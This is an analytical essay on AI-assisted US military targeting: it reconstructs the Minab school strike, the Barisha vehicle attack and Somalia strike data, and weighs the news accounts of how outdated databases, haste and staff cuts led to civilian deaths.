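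Armies may lack even a record of whether they used AI. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes a joint investigation with Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. The investigators identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian killed in strikes that the United States had acknowledged carrying out with AI's help. Central Command later said it "did not know", apparently referring to whether AI had played a part in the strike. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that in late 2024 the US military accepted that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. If the military kept no record of the software's part in the strike, it can't tell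 whether the mistake came from Maven or from an analyst.

### Minab: a school in a military database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The target was a fixed site from a database, not something a detector had found in drone video. The strike is relevant here because the Maven Smart System, which merges drone feeds with other intelligence, also carried the outdated record of the site.

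The school once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, concluded from satellite images that a wall was built between the two between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images show the separating walls and entrances complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

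In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that US personnel reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the main database.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Staff had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, work that had previously taken weeks or months, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*. If they had 48 hours, a single team would have had less than three minutes for each target, while 20 teams working in parallel would have had almost an hour.

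Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the time as about 10:45 a.m., citing the provincial governor.

A United Nations fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Several earlier counts were higher. The Inquirer reported at least 175 dead on 11 March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165, and Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) breaks down the final figure of 156 that Minab's prosecutor announced in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician.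 The prosecutor's figure and the UN mission's differ by one, so a toll in the high 150s is the most credible.

### Competing explanations

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor on 18 March, was the first detailed defence of the software. Bloomberg published its reconstruction in September, and the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports Bloomberg's findings. The table lists these accounts alongside the company's statement and the official inquiries.

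| Account | Basis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor's sources, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Analysts failed to update the target list, and AI might have caught the mistake |
| Bloomberg, September | Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry, and more than two dozen other people | Old data, haste, staff cuts and overreliance on AI combined |
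| Palantir, September | Company statement | No evidence that its software was at fault |
| UN mission, September | Its own investigation | Reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime |
| Pentagon inquiry | Internal records and interviews | Unpublished as of 23 October |

Despite their differing headlines, Semafor and Bloomberg both trace the error to a wrong entry in a human-made database, and neither claims that a program chose to attack a school. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He was probably right, but that doesn't explain why the person thought the school was a military site.

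Albergotti's and Bloomberg's sources differ on what the software did with the wrong entry. Albergotti's said that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that a site like Minab would have come from a list built up over decades. Much of this is inference from normal practice, as phrases such as "it's likely" show. Bloomberg's sources, who had worked on the inquiry, said that the wrong classification went into Maven, which then included the site among those it recommended for the first day.

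Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or conflicting intelligence, according to Bloomberg's sources, who did not know why the staff believed this. An investigator could check the training material and the contract to find out whether the army or the supplier had misled users by promising such a function, or whether users had wrongly assumed it existed.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Its defence about the data is strong, because Palantir does not run the military's target database. Its defence about identifying deficiencies is weaker, because after the strike Palantir gave Maven new functions to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was technically possible and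 that a buyer could have asked for one, though it does not prove that the older version was defective.

Albergotti called the changes in the satellite images "subtle", which is hard to accept because they included a playground with a football pitch. According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old pictures that did not show the school. This is puzzling, because pictures of that age would date from about 2019, when the pitch already existed. They may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognised. The first two explanations would mean bad data and the third human error, so the investigator needs the image files to tell which happened.

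### Many reviewers, one wrong record

The New Indian Express reports that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers and commanders reviewed the target, and that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout.

If five reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing the mistake, all five would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But if they all relied on the same database entry, they had in effect only one chance to catch it. A lawyer couldn't correct the classification by reading it more carefully; somebody had to look for other evidence. That evidence was easy to find, because the school had its own website and was active on social media.

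CNN's sources described a different failure, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency".

If that happened, "overreliance on AI" poorly describes at least part of the failure, because staff disregarded software that was right. Both accounts may still be true, since the platform with the alerts may not have been Maven. The alert may also have appeared on so many entries that it no longer stood out. If, for example, 600 of 1,000 targets had one and each fresh check took 30 minutes, checking those 600 would have taken 300 hours of work.

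To settle this, the investigator needs the log of dismissed warnings. If an analyst dismissed a warning about Minab, that was a human error. If a senior officer had told staff to skip all such checks, it was a command error, and the analyst may have had no real choice. If no warning appeared for this site, the fault lies in the software's design or in the dates recorded in the database.

A log would also show what Claude did, which news reports describe differently. The Decoder wrote that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Officials cited by the Times thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but they spoke less than two weeks after the strike, before most of the investigation had taken place.

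### Official findings and official silence

The UN mission reached a legal rather than a technical conclusion. According to EconoTimes, the mission found reasonable grounds to think that the attackers had committed the war crime of targeting a civilian object, while Zee News reports a finding that the attack was indiscriminate. These are different violations, because the first concerns what the attackers aimed at and the second concerns a failure to direct an attack at a specific military target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and nobody has been tried. A White House spokeswoman responded by criticizing the record of the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and did not address the evidence.

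The Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, a US official told the Associated Press (2026). Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN (carried by KEYT) that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is a fair reason for some delay, but by September officials were saying the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

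The delay affects how much weight these explanations can be given. Nearly all the detail comes from anonymous officials, and many outlets repeat one Bloomberg investigation, so the 2019 note has only one source even if several newspapers report it.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command has added more public information, such as websites and social media, and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

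These changes address the right problem, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the new functions had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many anomalies the functions miss or how many of their flags are false.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 114 flags, 16 are correct, and four civilian sites stay on the list unflagged. Checking every flag takes 114 hours if each takes an hour. Staff under the pressure of late February might well dismiss these warnings too, unless a rule stops a flagged target from going forward until somebody has checked it.

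Maven also still can't correct the military's authoritative database. If an analyst sees a flag and removes a school from one strike list, its old classification stays in the database until somebody changes it there. Another team may then retrieve the old classification for another list.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single case, so it can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians in general. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, tries to answer that question from a longer record. It compares the two years before Maven reached the American base at Baledogle, Somalia, in December 2017 with the two years after. The December 2017 date comes from Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures, and the deaths per strike and the changes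 are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up 32% |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | |

More strikes account for most of the extra deaths. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the increase to 153 strikes would have raised civilian deaths from 25 to about 60. The other 19 extra deaths come from the higher number of deaths per strike.

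Chance could explain some of the rest. The harmful strikes number about nine of 64 (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true share of harmful strikes had not changed, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about a quarter of the time. Death counts vary even more, because one strike on a crowded house can change the total for a whole year.

Other changes came at nearly the same time as Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Shabibi names them and says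 that other factors contributed.

The rise in strikes also seems to have begun before Maven. The War Horse, using Airwars data, counts 19 strikes in 2016. If both counts use the same definition, about 45 of the 64 earlier strikes fell outside 2016, nearly all of them in 2017, so the annual number had more than doubled before the software arrived.

The date the software arrived also doesn't show when operators were using it. Kraus recounts in Lawfare that the special operators in Somalia disconnected the first software, so it can't have caused any strike while it was off. If operators reconnected it a year later, a comparison that starts in December 2017 counts many strikes that had nothing to do with the software as "after Maven".

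The counts are uncertain. In February 2020 US Africa Command, which runs American operations in most of Africa, said that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had harmed only two civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars put the number of deaths as much as 6,800 per cent higher, which works out at about 138. Airwars depends partly on local reports, which may be wrong or missing. If local reporting improved after 2017, some of the recorded increase would be due to more complete counts.

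Shabibi's central claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, but this comparison could not have provided such evidence. Suppose the looser rules raised deaths per strike by 65 per cent and Maven cut them by 20 per cent. Deaths per strike would then rise by 32 per cent, as in the table. The data would also fit if Maven had made things worse and the new rules had less effect than people assume.

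The analysis is more useful against the claim that AI has already made American strikes safer. That claim also needs evidence, and deaths in Somalia went up. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny contains no figures. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a focus of the company's current message.

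A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the military could supply a list of which strikes used AI, and it rarely discloses this. The comparison may also be getting harder to make. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If so, there are hardly any strikes in that war without Maven to compare.

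An investigation also has to question the rules, as a case from Somalia shows. In April 2018, an American strike killed a woman, Luul, and a child, Mariam. Africa Command acknowledged the deaths, but the Pentagon inquiry that The Intercept later published found that staff had followed standard procedures. If so, the procedures allowed the attack, and disciplining or retraining the crew would not prevent another like it.

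### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, three men were driving home. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, says that most surveillance was trained on the compound and that Maven detected a vehicle people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told NPR they had finished a day's work at an olive press and were having fun on the drive.

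The detector correctly found a vehicle at Barisha. In a test, the vehicle would have counted as a find that human observers had missed, like the shepherd Maven spotted in a replay. But the shepherd was a reason to hold fire, while the vehicle became a target. A detector with higher recall gives commanders more chances to spare people and also to attack them by mistake.

To find the error, an investigator would need to know what words were on the screen. If the label was only "vehicle", the commander would have had to judge for himself whether it was hostile, a judgement already partly made in the label "enemy vehicle". The investigator would also need to know how long the commander had between the alert and the order. With ten seconds during a raid, he may only have been able to guess, but five minutes would have been enough to follow the vehicle and see whether it was heading for the compound.

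The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Anyone who publicly assessed the claim before then would have looked for mistakes by pilots and commanders and never asked about the software.

### Fewer people to look for mistakes

The Pentagon once had a programme for this kind of learning. It began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks in depth before an attack, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. She reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025, while Military Times reports that the cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre and Central Command's team came in February 2026. The work may have stopped before the posts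 were cut. Central Command's team was reduced from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

A full team might have caught the mistake. If staff had three days to approve 1,000 targets and worked 12-hour shifts, ten people could have spent about 22 minutes on each target, enough to search the internet for a school, while one person could have spent only about two. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Some of them may have lost their jobs in the cuts, but a full team would at least have had more time to check each target.

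The loss is as serious after a strike as before it. If one in a hundred of the 13,500 strikes in Iran led to a credible report of civilian harm, there would be 135 cases to investigate. If each case took one person a week, ten people could finish them in about three months, but one person would need more than two and a half years. By then, developers would have replaced the model and most of the staff would have moved to other posts.

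The public is also getting less information. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December, but had stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. Researchers who repeat the Airwars comparison for current software will have more strikes to study but less official data to check their counts against.

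Some official inquiry continues. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted, in a report required by Congress, that two American attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). In October Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. But Hudson points out that no rule requires the military to pause, submit to an independent audit or give a public account after a strike like the one on Minab.

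Congress may require at least a report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the House committee's defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the Minab report to submit it to the committee, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The House deadline is weak because it starts only when the report is complete. In October, the Pentagon was still saying publicly that the investigation was going on, while officials privately called it all but finished.
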